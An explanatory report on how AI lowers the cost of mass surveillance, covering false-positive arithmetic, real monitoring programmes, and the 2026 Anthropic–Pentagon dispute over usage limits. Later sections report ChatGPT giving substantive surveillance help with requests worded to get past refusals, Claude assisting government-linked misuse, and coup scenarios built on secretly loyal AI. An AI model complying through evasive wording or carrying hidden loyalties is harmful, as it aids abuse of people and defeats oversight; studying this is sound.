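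By 2025 the software was far better, but ICE still planned to hire people. WIRED reported that October that the agency wanted nearly 30 contractors at two centres, in Vermont and California, to search social media for leads on people it might deport. In urgent cases they would have half an hour to produce a result. ICE also asked bidders how they would use AI. The two plans were for different tasks, so the drop from 180 people to 30 doesn't measure how much labour AI has saved.

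The Lever reported in the same month that ICE had agreed to pay $5.7 million over five years for software from Zignal Labs, which says it analyses more than eight billion posts a day. At $1.14 million a year, the software costs about as much as nine FBI agents did in Bankston and Soltani's estimate. No agency could hire enough people to read eight billion posts a day, so the software has not replaced staff who did that work.

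Privacy International also cites reports that the US government used AI in early 2025 to review the social media accounts of student visa holders, under the name "Catch and Revoke". The country has about 1.1 million foreign students. If a person spent ten minutes on each student, a single review would take about 108 people a year to complete. A large government could staff one such review, but repeating it every week would take about 5,600 people.

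### Prison calls

In prisons, too, software is mostly doing work that staff never managed to do, rather than replacing them. Federal prisons were already short of people to read letters and listen to calls.

Some jails already use Verus, a LEO Technologies product that transcribes calls and searches them for keywords. Language models can do more than search for keywords. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2025 that Securus, which provides phone services to American prisons, had trained a model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. The company was testing AI tools that look for signs of planned crimes during calls, with a person reviewing whatever the tools flag. Securus said its monitoring in general had helped disrupt human trafficking and gang activity, but it did not identify any case that the new models had uncovered.

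The cost of monitoring calls may not limit prisons for long. In October 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which caps the price of prison calls, voted to let phone companies pass on security costs, such as monitoring, to inmates and their families.

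## What work is left for people once machines do the reading?

When software flags a message as suspicious, a person still has to check whether it is right and then act on it, so faster analysis does not necessarily lead to more action. The detectives in the earlier wiretap example ended up with more leads than they could handle. Real software adds to such a backlog because many of its leads are wrong, and people have to spend time checking them to find out which.

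The number of wrong leads depends largely on the base rate, the share of real cases in the population being searched. When real cases are rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false positives, which are items wrongly flagged as matches.

### A search of 10 million people

The figures in this example are invented, and the rest is arithmetic. An agency searches the messages of 10 million people for 100 who are planning an attack. Its classifier detects 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

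- true flags: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false flags: 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999

Only about one flag in 1,000 is right. If an officer needs two hours to check each one, checking them all would take about 200,000 hours a year, or 118 officers working 1,700 hours each. At $50 an hour, the checking would cost $10 million. Having a cheap model read a year of speech from all 10 million people would cost $7.8 million, at the 78 cents per person worked out earlier.

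More generally, suppose *N* people include *T* targets. The software detects a share *s* of the targets and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, and each check takes *h* hours. Then

hours of follow-up = *h* × [*sT* + *f*(*N* − *T*)]

When targets are rare, nearly all the work comes from false positives. Raising detection from 99 to 100 percent would find one more planner and add two hours of work, while halving the false positive rate would save 100,000 hours.

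The agency could therefore have a second, more capable model reread the flagged messages. If it removes 90 percent of the false flags and keeps all the true ones, about 10,000 false flags remain. The agency would then need 12 officers instead of 118 to check the remaining flags, which would take about 20,000 hours. One flag in 102 would be correct. Two more rounds of filtering of the same quality would leave about 100 false flags and 99 true ones.

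Real checks probably can't be stacked like this, because the calculation assumes that each one catches mistakes the others missed. Every model that reads the same messages may wrongly flag a thriller writer who asks friends about explosives. If 5,000 of the original false flags are of this kind, rereading the messages will always leave at least 5,000, although a check against different evidence, such as travel records, might remove some of them. Each check will also discard some real planners. If three checks lose 5 percent each, 85 of the 99 remain.

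### Tips that nobody has time to pursue

American internet companies must report the child sexual abuse material they find to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation, runs the tipline and passes the reports on to the police. Software finds much of this material, largely by comparing files with known images. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the tipline received 21.3 million reports that year, and 1.9 million of them concerned a particular US state. NCMEC marked about 53,000 of all the reports, or one in 400, as urgent.

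Indiana's figures give an idea of how many tips the police can pursue. The state's task force received 29,635 tips in 2025, carried out 3,164 investigations, made 499 arrests and rescued 126 children from continuing abuse, according to WIBC's *ISP Grows ICAC Task Force to Over 500 Officers to Protect Kids*. That is one investigation for every nine tips and one arrest for every 59. Some investigations may not have started with a tip, so the share of tips investigated could be even lower. Tips rose by 38 percent in a year, while the task force grew by 11 percent, from 470 officers to 520, over roughly the same period.

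Nationally, between 5 and 7.6 percent of reports lead to an arrest, according to two estimates cited by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors and staff at NCMEC and internet companies. A single detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, which leaves 51 minutes for each, but an investigation takes much longer. Detectives usually start with only an internet address and spend weeks or months on subpoenas and warrants to learn who used it, according to a lieutenant in Hamilton County, Indiana, quoted in WRTV's *Hamilton County task force leading the fight against internet sex crimes*. More detectives would help only up to a point. One officer told Grossman and colleagues that even with ten of him, he would still need people to carry out searches,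 interview witnesses and examine devices.

Most of these reports are probably correct in that the reported image is illegal. But the police cannot tell from the image whether the person who uploaded it is also abusing a child. Two reports of a single old image can look the same even though one will lead nowhere and the other to a child in danger. One such report led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. Software might learn to rank reports by their likely outcome, but Grossman and colleagues note that the police do not have to tell NCMEC how their cases ended, so there is presumably little reliable data to train or test it on.

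Automating the first stage of review can add work at the last. If software matched a file to a known image but nobody at the company looked at it, some courts require the police to get a warrant before opening it. In *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah describe a typical morning in which a detective obtains such a warrant and finds a meme that the whole office has seen many times. An employee could have prevented this by looking at the file for a few seconds, but companies have a good reason to spare their staff from seeing these files.

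Tips about online child sexual abuse in North Carolina have increased elevenfold since 2019, to more than 52,000 last year, according to Urgente24's *La IA multiplicó el abuso sexual infantil online*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The commander of the state's task force said his team spends much of its time on cases that any human reviewer would dismiss at once, such as teenage gamers whose crude insults an automated system reports as sexual solicitation. AI-generated images also take up time because investigators have to work out whether the child in the picture is real.

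Companies can make their reports more useful. In 2025, Amazon's AI business sent more than 1.1 million reports about material in its training data, but none contained usable information about an offender or victim. After Senator Charles Grassley questioned eight companies, NCMEC wrote that their reports had "significantly improved", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

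Detection also does some good without the police. Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) describes using language models to look for adverts that seem harmless but lead to abuse material elsewhere, and running new sweeps for material that older systems missed. Meta can block the links and close the accounts itself, but somebody still has to find the children. In June 2026 four agents in Tennessee were trying to identify and locate more than 150 victims of sexual extortion, according to the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation's *TBI Warns of Growing Financial Sextortion Threat Targeting Children*.

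American banks have a similar system for reporting suspected money laundering. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, published figures from 19 of them for the previous year. Staff at those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4 percent of the reports. If that share held for all 19, there would be one follow-up for every 625 alerts.

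The banks want lighter rules, and their figure understates how much the reports get used, because investigators can search the national database for a suspect's name without contacting the bank. IRS criminal investigators said in 2024 that in more than four-fifths of the cases they had recently recommended for prosecution, the main suspect appeared in filings under the same law. A report that nobody follows up may still become useful years later, once someone has another reason to look at the customer.

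### Alarms that need somebody on the spot

A bank report can wait, but police have to check a facial recognition match before the person walks away. The criminologist Pete Fussey and the lawyer Daragh Murray observed six of the London police's early trials of live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, and published their findings in 2019. They could assess 42 matches. Officers who compared the pictures judged 26 of these credible and sent colleagues to stop the people. Four disappeared into the crowd, and only eight of the 22 whom officers stopped were the people the police wanted.

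The software has since become far more accurate. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police used it 203 times and scanned more than three million faces. The force received about 2,000 alerts, counted ten as false, and made 962 arrests. That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces, so the base rate is no longer much of a problem. However, these figures cannot show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised.

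The remaining work is mostly waiting. Each facial recognition deployment produced about ten alerts and fewer than five arrests, but officers had to be there the whole time. If a deployment used 20 officers for six hours (an assumption, not a police figure), each arrest would have taken about 25 officer-hours. When the force mounted fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, it said it would switch on facial recognition only when officers were nearby to respond, so the availability of officers to follow up alerts limits how much the police collect there.

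In schools, somebody is usually close enough to respond, but they may respond too quickly. In 2025 the Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where the school district used Gaggle, a program that scans what students write and store in their school accounts. Gaggle flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that were homework. The other 400 or so deserved some attention. A school that prevents even one suicide this way has a good reason to tolerate the false alarms, as long as they lead to no more than a short conversation.

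They sometimes lead to much more. The same investigation described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke in an online chat at school about killing people. She was arrested, strip-searched and held overnight in a cell. In October 2025 a camera system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Security staff looked at the picture and correctly cancelled the alert, but the principal did not notice the cancellation, and police officers, also unaware of it, handcuffed the boy at gunpoint.

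China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in the Xinjiang region, shows what a state can do when it is willing to supply enough staff. The platform combines records from checkpoints, phones and other sources, and flags people whose behaviour it classes as suspicious. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the officials' phone app in 2019 and found that officials still had to visit the people the platform selected, investigate them and fill in forms about each one.

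In Xinjiang, automated analysis went together with a large increase in security staff. According to a secret bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a police surveillance platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region in a single week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and criminally detained another 706. Two flags in three therefore led to detention, whereas perhaps one report in 15 to the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual exploitation, leads to an arrest. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertised security jobs in Xinjiang in the year before the summer of 2017, many times the earlier annual average.

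The authorities also sped up each case by requiring hardly any proof. Another leaked bulletin told officials to check 40,557 users of a file-sharing app one by one, and to send people for training if they could not clear them of suspicion. An official who only needs to remain suspicious can finish a case in an afternoon, rather than the months it may take to find evidence of a crime.

### Penalties without investigators

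With a speed camera, software can do the follow-up too. It measures the speed, reads the number plate, looks up the owner and prints the penalty. New York City issues several million $50 speeding penalties a year this way. A technician still has to certify each penalty, but checking a photograph takes far less time than stopping a car.

Automatic penalties have benefits. In 2010, the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical and public health evidence, reviewed 35 studies and found that crashes near speed cameras fell by 8 to 49 percent. The studies varied in quality, but all of them found a reduction. Automatic penalties also prevent officers from letting off drivers they know.

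Someone still has to decide in advance what counts as one offence. Lisa Shay and three co-authors tested how hard this is in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper from a 2013 conference on robotics and law (covered in Robohub's *We Robot Conference*, 2013). According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, they recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to find violations and issue mock tickets. Although all the programmers had the same speeds and limits, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit.

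The instructions explained part of the difference. The researchers asked one group to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent, and gave a third group a specification that a lawyer had reviewed. Programs that followed the letter of the law issued many tickets, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The specification reduced but did not eliminate the variation within the third group.

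According to a passage of the paper on Slashdot, the numbers could differ so much because an automated system can measure speed continuously, which no police officer can, so the programmers had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver spends 20 minutes of the hour slightly over the limit, in 15 separate stretches. Programs based on different but defensible interpretations of the speed limit would produce very different totals. One that counts readings issues 1,200 tickets, one that counts stretches issues 15, and one that ignores anything up to 10 miles an hour over the limit may issue none.

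The tickets were mock ones from a single drive, and a real authority would presumably notice if it fined one person 1,200 times in a morning. New York law avoids the worst of the problem by having cameras penalise only drivers more than 10 miles an hour over the limit. But police officers had been making such decisions at the roadside without having to write them down, and few other offences are as easy to define as speeding.

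Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can happen when an automatic penalty rests on a bad rule. From 2015 the government compared the fortnightly earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual tax records. When the two didn't match, the system often spread the annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while unemployed, and would receive a demand for repayment.

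Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, while the automated system, at its peak, sent about 20,000 letters a week. People who disputed a debt had to find payslips that were often years old, which shifted much of the checking from paid officials to the people under suspicion. In 2021, the judge who approved a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

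### Reviewers who agree with the machine

Governments often promise that a person will approve every decision. This is less of a safeguard if reviewers tend to treat the system's output as correct, a habit known as automation bias. A Just Security article warns of this in intelligence work, where a wrong flag can make someone lose an immigration benefit or put them on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge. The system's confidence estimates may not help reviewers much, since in one study the article cites, five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20 to 60 percent.

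Medicine has better measurements of automation bias than policing does. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 to 45 percent, though they had the image in front of them. Police officers may behave differently, but they usually have less training in comparing faces than a radiologist has in reading scans.

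The London officers rejected 16 of the 42 matches, but police elsewhere have sometimes acted on a match without checking it. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 American police departments had arrested people after a facial-recognition match without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own rules. At least eight people in the United States are known to have been wrongly arrested after such matches.

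Time pressure makes proper review less likely. If each review took two hours, 12 officers would need a year to get through the 10,099 flags that remain after the second automated check in the invented search. At 30 seconds per flag, one officer could finish in about two weeks. But if that officer approved 95 percent of them, about 9,500 innocent people would go on to the next stage with a human signature on their files.

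Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake. When 101 flags in 102 are false, an officer who has dismissed a hundred in a row may well dismiss the real one too. Which mistake is more common probably depends on the consequences for the reviewer. An analyst who fears blame for a missed attack will approve too many flags, while a detective who has to investigate every flag he approves has good reason to approve fewer.

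### More people to check

Better software saves staff time only if the agency keeps searching the same number of people. In the invented example, the second check reduced the false flags from 100,000 to 10,000. If the agency then searches 100 million people instead of 10 million, it will have 100,000 false flags again.

British police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, according to figures the Guardian and Liberty Investigates published in 2025. They sent out facial-recognition vans at least 256 times, up from 63. Greater accuracy and political support probably contributed to the increase as much as lower cost did.

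American visa checks have expanded further. In August 2025 the State Department told the Associated Press that all 55 million or so people with valid US visas were subject to continuous vetting. At the staffing ratio that Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned in 2018, this would take about 990,000 monitors. The new checks are surely much lighter for most visa holders, and the government has not said how much of the work is automated. Still, the government could hardly have proposed vetting so many people continuously if officials had to do the reading.

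The number of flags doesn't always rise, and when it does, cheaper analysis may not be the reason. Reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 21.3 million in 2025, partly because NCMEC began letting companies bundle related reports. From 2024 to 2025, reports of adults enticing children online rose by 158 percent, which NCMEC attributes in part to a 2024 law that required companies to report them.

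### When false positives protect people

Large numbers of false flags can protect people if the number of follow-ups is fixed. Suppose the agency in the invented search can follow up only 5,000 flags a year and picks them at random. From the original 100,098 flags, it will reach about five planners and 4,995 innocent people. After the second automated check, the same number of follow-ups will reach 49 planners and 4,951 innocent people. The agency finds about ten times as many planners with the better software, but disturbs almost as many innocent people as before. With the less accurate software, everyone flagged has a 95 percent chance of being left alone, including the planners. That same protection leaves a child at risk when the abuser is somewhere in a detective's pile of 2,000 reports.

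The protection disappears when acting on a flag takes little work. Every additional false positive in Robodebt could mean another letter, and in Xinjiang it could mean another person in a camp. It also disappears when the flag itself causes the harm. An American bank that has reported a customer several times may close the account even if no detective has read the reports, and the law forbids the bank to tell the customer about them.

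Nor do officials have to choose at random. Take an opposition group with 2,000 members, none of whom has done anything wrong. A single search with a 1 percent false positive rate will flag about 20 of them. If the agency runs 50 searches for different offences, and the errors are independent, the chance that a given member is flagged at least once is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5 percent

That is about 790 people. The agency may have time to question only ten of them, but an official who wants to harass the group can choose its ten most effective organisers from the list and cite a flag to justify each choice.

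## Who can refuse when software does the watching?

An official who wants to use a list of flags against ten political organisers needs somebody to run the searches, write up the files and keep quiet about it. Some of the people doing that work may deliberately work slowly, refuse or talk to a journalist. If software does it instead, the official has fewer people to persuade, and a refusal can come only from the company that supplies the software or from the way the software behaves.

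### The argument from many cooperating people

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, argued in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a March 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, that authoritarian governments have needed large, obedient bureaucracies to spy on their citizens. The Soviet KGB went through repeated purges to keep its staff loyal. An AI workforce, in Barak's view, would serve whoever controlled its training or instructions, and would not leak, blow the whistle or disobey an illegal order.

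Barak imagines AI replacing the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority. The agency's leaders could then open investigations into their political enemies on a large scale. Even a well-trained AI agent might not object, because it would see only one file and have no way of knowing why someone had chosen that taxpayer. A human inspector who reads the news may notice that everyone on this month's list gave money to the same party.

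The tax office fits the argument well because most of what it does to people is paperwork, but arrests require officers. When Xinjiang introduced its automated platform, it also recruited a huge number of security staff, any of whom could in principle have refused. But an officer sent to one address knows much less about the operation than the analysts who chose the address, and so has less reason to object.

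*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies similar reasoning to seizures of power. Coup plotters have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the paper describes three ways advanced AI could remove that need. Leaders could replace their staff with systems loyal only to them, developers could build in a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. Much of this concerns systems well beyond today's. Mass surveillance requires less capability, since current models can already read messages and write reports.

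The argument can overstate what is lost when software replaces human watchers. Most Stasi informants seem to have cooperated willingly, and the British camera operators needed no persuading to follow teenagers. Human reluctance is an unreliable protection, but people, unlike copies of a model, differ from each other.

If a programme needs 1,000 analysts, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing an order to target a peaceful party, about 20 will refuse. The chance that nobody does is 0.98^1,000, or about one in 600 million. The other 980 can carry on, but 20 people now know about the order and object to it. If 1,000 copies of one model replace the analysts, the copies will tend to respond alike. If they all respond identically, there is a 98 percent chance that none refuses and a 2 percent chance that all do. The few people who train the model largely decide whether it dependably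 obeys, which removes refusal as an obstacle, or dependably refuses, which obstructs the programme more than scattered objectors would.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that describes how the model should behave. In it, Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the help of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can still hold the people in charge to account, and whether they are acting openly.

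Claude's constitution leaves two large gaps. It covers Claude's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic also instructs Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because the company does not yet trust the model's judgement on this. That caution is reasonable, given how often automated systems raise false alarms. But it means that when Claude replaces an analyst, it can refuse to do the work but cannot disclose it to outsiders on its own initiative, and disclosure brought down the Army's domestic spying programme in 1970.

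### Two limits in a military contract

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, tested whether a vendor can refuse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. The department began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and came to allow analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

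These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the scoring could not block anything. If an official had used Claude Gov to spy on Americans in bulk, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from an insider.

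In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. On surveillance, the company argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". In effect, it wanted to keep a limit in the contract because practical limits were disappearing and the law had not replaced them.

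The department wanted no supplier to set limits beyond the law. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include a clause permitting any lawful use. He met Amodei on February 24, called the company's concerns understandable, and said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because they implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

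Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, but gave the military and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth also banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still negotiating by email and told Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

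### One designation struck down, another upheld

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company went to two courts. It filed in both on March 9, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In California, Lin temporarily sided with Anthropic on March 26 and gave her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The designation also did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. But Lin did not give vendors a right to military contracts, and she noted that nobody disputed that the department was free to choose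 another supplier.

In Washington, however, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one.

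The majority held that the law applied whether or not the company meant any harm, because it concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from doing certain tasks. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use this ability to block work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own restrictions does not pose the sort of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

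The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved the problems, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). One such occasion was presumably at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which found that the commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts. If the ruling stands, a vendor may therefore risk its government business by training a model to refuse requests, as well as by writing limits into a contract. A company that wants military work now has a reason to train a model that never refuses officials.

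The ruling may not stand. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority had extended a law against hostile foreign actors to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

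The refusal has hurt Anthropic but not crippled it. The department cancelled its contracts, including one worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in other business. Yet it listed its shares in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays an interview Michael gave to CNBC the day after the listing. A small supplier that depended on military contracts could hardly have taken the same risk.

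### The terms other companies accepted

Anthropic's competitors objected less to the department's demand. By late February 2026, xAI had accepted a clause allowing all lawful use, and Michael said that OpenAI and Google had agreed to one in principle, according to Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic*. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In May the department made agreements with eight companies. These presumably also permit any lawful use, because Hegseth's January order applied to all AI contracts.

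OpenAI nevertheless says its contract has limits. Barak, giving his own opinion and not the company's, writes that it rules out mass surveillance of people in the United States, including by analysing personal data that the government has bought. The contract also prohibits using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. For now, OpenAI will not work with the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and its leaders have promised to announce any change. The contract does not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners, which Barak admits worries him.

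On paper, these limits look much like the ones that got Anthropic blacklisted. But OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how far it restricts anything the law would allow. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater", though he was hardly a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer.

Barak himself thinks the wording matters less than enforcement. OpenAI can run its own safeguards around the model and place its own engineers with the department, neither of which Anthropic seems to have had with Claude Gov. He argues that the safeguards need not be perfect, because mass surveillance takes a great many requests. If a safeguard catches each improper request with probability *d*, and the operation needs *m* of them, then

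chance of escaping notice = (1 − *d*)^*m*

Even if *d* is only 1 percent, an operation of 1,000 requests has about one chance in 23,000 of going unnoticed. This calculation holds only if each request gives the safeguard an independent chance to detect the operation. If every request looks harmless by itself, as in Barak's own example of the tax audits, *d* may be close to zero for all of them. An engineer who sees a flag must also be willing to report it and free to do so in a classified setting. The safeguard therefore still depends on human conscience, but that of a few company employees instead of a large bureaucracy.

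Employees have used this power before. In 2019, after staff protests, Google gave up its part in Project Maven, a military programme for analysing drone footage, but the programme continued without it. In March 2026 a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Staff protests can make a contract embarrassing for a company, but so far they have not stopped the government from finding another supplier.

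### How often ChatGPT helps

A model could refuse even where its maker has signed a permissive contract. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) tested how a widely used model behaves by submitting 110 surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 and judging every answer by hand. Half the requests stated the task in plain language, and the rest were worded to get past refusals. An answer counted as compliance if it gave substantive help, even with a warning or a stated refusal.

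On first attempts, ChatGPT complied with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60 percent) and 40 of the 55 requests in the other half, for a total of 73 of 110 (66 percent). When Hussain added some text to the 22 plain requests that had failed and tried them again, eight succeeded. The table gives the results by category.

| Category | Requests | Complied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined systems, such as social credit schemes | 12 | 11 | 92% |
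| Physical infrastructure, such as camera networks | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 12 | 71% |
| Inferring private attributes, such as health or politics | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| Writing surveillance software | 17 | 11 | 65% |
| Automated monitoring over many steps | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 8 | 44% |

Some of these requests would be ordinary from the right person. A city engineer may need to know how far apart to place cameras, and a haulage company may want to detect drivers who are falling asleep. Others, such as a request for a tool to suppress protests, are much harder to defend. ChatGPT responded to that request by saying it could not help with identifying or "neutralising" dissidents, but then described how a surveillance system would find the organisers.

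Warnings were uncommon. Of the 40 successful answers in the half that used evasive wording, 35 neither mentioned law or ethics nor suggested a more private alternative.

Hussain acknowledges that the percentages describe this set of requests, not ChatGPT's behaviour in general. Hussain developed the requests by trying them on ChatGPT and kept the kinds of evasive wording that had worked in a pilot, which probably raised the compliance rate for the evasively worded half. The two halves also covered different tasks, so the gap between 60 and 73 percent does not measure how much the wording helped. OpenAI does not disclose which model its public site uses, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

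The study also measured advice and code, which a security service could get from its own engineers or a vendor. The category closest to replacing an analyst was automated monitoring, where ChatGPT complied with only two of seven plain requests. That result is more encouraging, but seven requests are too few to rely on. Hussain also didn't ask ChatGPT to read many real messages and report on the people who wrote them, which is what an intelligence agency would mostly want.

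Some of that evidence comes from real cases. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes how Claude responded to users linked to governments. Claude refused some requests and gave way on others, as it did with the Chinese police student. In other cases it did the work, apparently without recognising its purpose. Anthropic then banned the customers, so the vendor refused after the model had failed to. OpenAI had done the same in February 2025, when it closed accounts linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights protests.

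Bans only close an account, and they come after some of the work is finished. In one hacking case that Anthropic describes, criminals used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks.

### Nobody elected the vendor

Hegseth's main objection was that "unelected tech executives" should not decide what the armed forces may do. The objection has considerable merit, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change surveillance law, but neither can easily remove the head of an AI company. A company that refuses to help with surveillance on grounds of conscience could later refuse to help with an investigation into its own taxes. People who welcome a company's veto over a government they distrust might object to the same veto over a government they support.

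The department also had a practical worry. Michael argued that weapons developers belong in a military supply chain, and that a supplier whose terms exclude weapons development is a risk to that chain. He has also said that Anthropic's leaders wanted the military to phone them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, which would be unworkable in a war.

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy. The company had offered to help the department move to another supplier. Declining to sell something is also a much weaker power than forbidding its use, at least while there are competitors, and the government used its freedom to buy elsewhere.

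Anthropic's supporters can also point out that elected governments have always had to work with people who might refuse. Nobody elected the head of Qwest, and James Comey was an appointed official when he refused to certify the NSA's warrantless programme. Transformer goes further, arguing that companies must defend civil liberties because the usual checks on the government are failing. It cites Department of Homeland Security subpoenas seeking the identities of people who had criticised immigration enforcement online. That gives companies a reason to refuse now, but it does not show that they would protect civil liberties well in general.

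The most defensible position is probably the one closest to Lin's. A company may decline, and the government may go elsewhere but must not punish the company for explaining why it declined. Elected officials still set policy, but they have to find a willing supplier. This position is harder to defend if one company is so far ahead that the government has no alternative, or if all the suppliers adopt the same limit, because they would then in effect be making law.

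### Using another model

If there are many suppliers, though, a refusal may achieve very little. A government can turn to another company or to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. If the government runs the model itself, no vendor can see the work or cut it off. The government can also train the model further, which may remove any tendency to refuse that the developer built in.

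Mali's intelligence service, which runs its own model, is the clearest example. Anthropic banned the consultant too late to prevent the interception system, though the ban may have made the system harder to repair or extend.

A substitute model may be worse. When researchers asked two models to guess people's politics from Reddit comments, the small downloadable one did barely better than chance. An agency that switches to a weaker model might miss more and wrongly flag more people. But a free model may already be good enough to transcribe or summarise calls, and better ones keep appearing.

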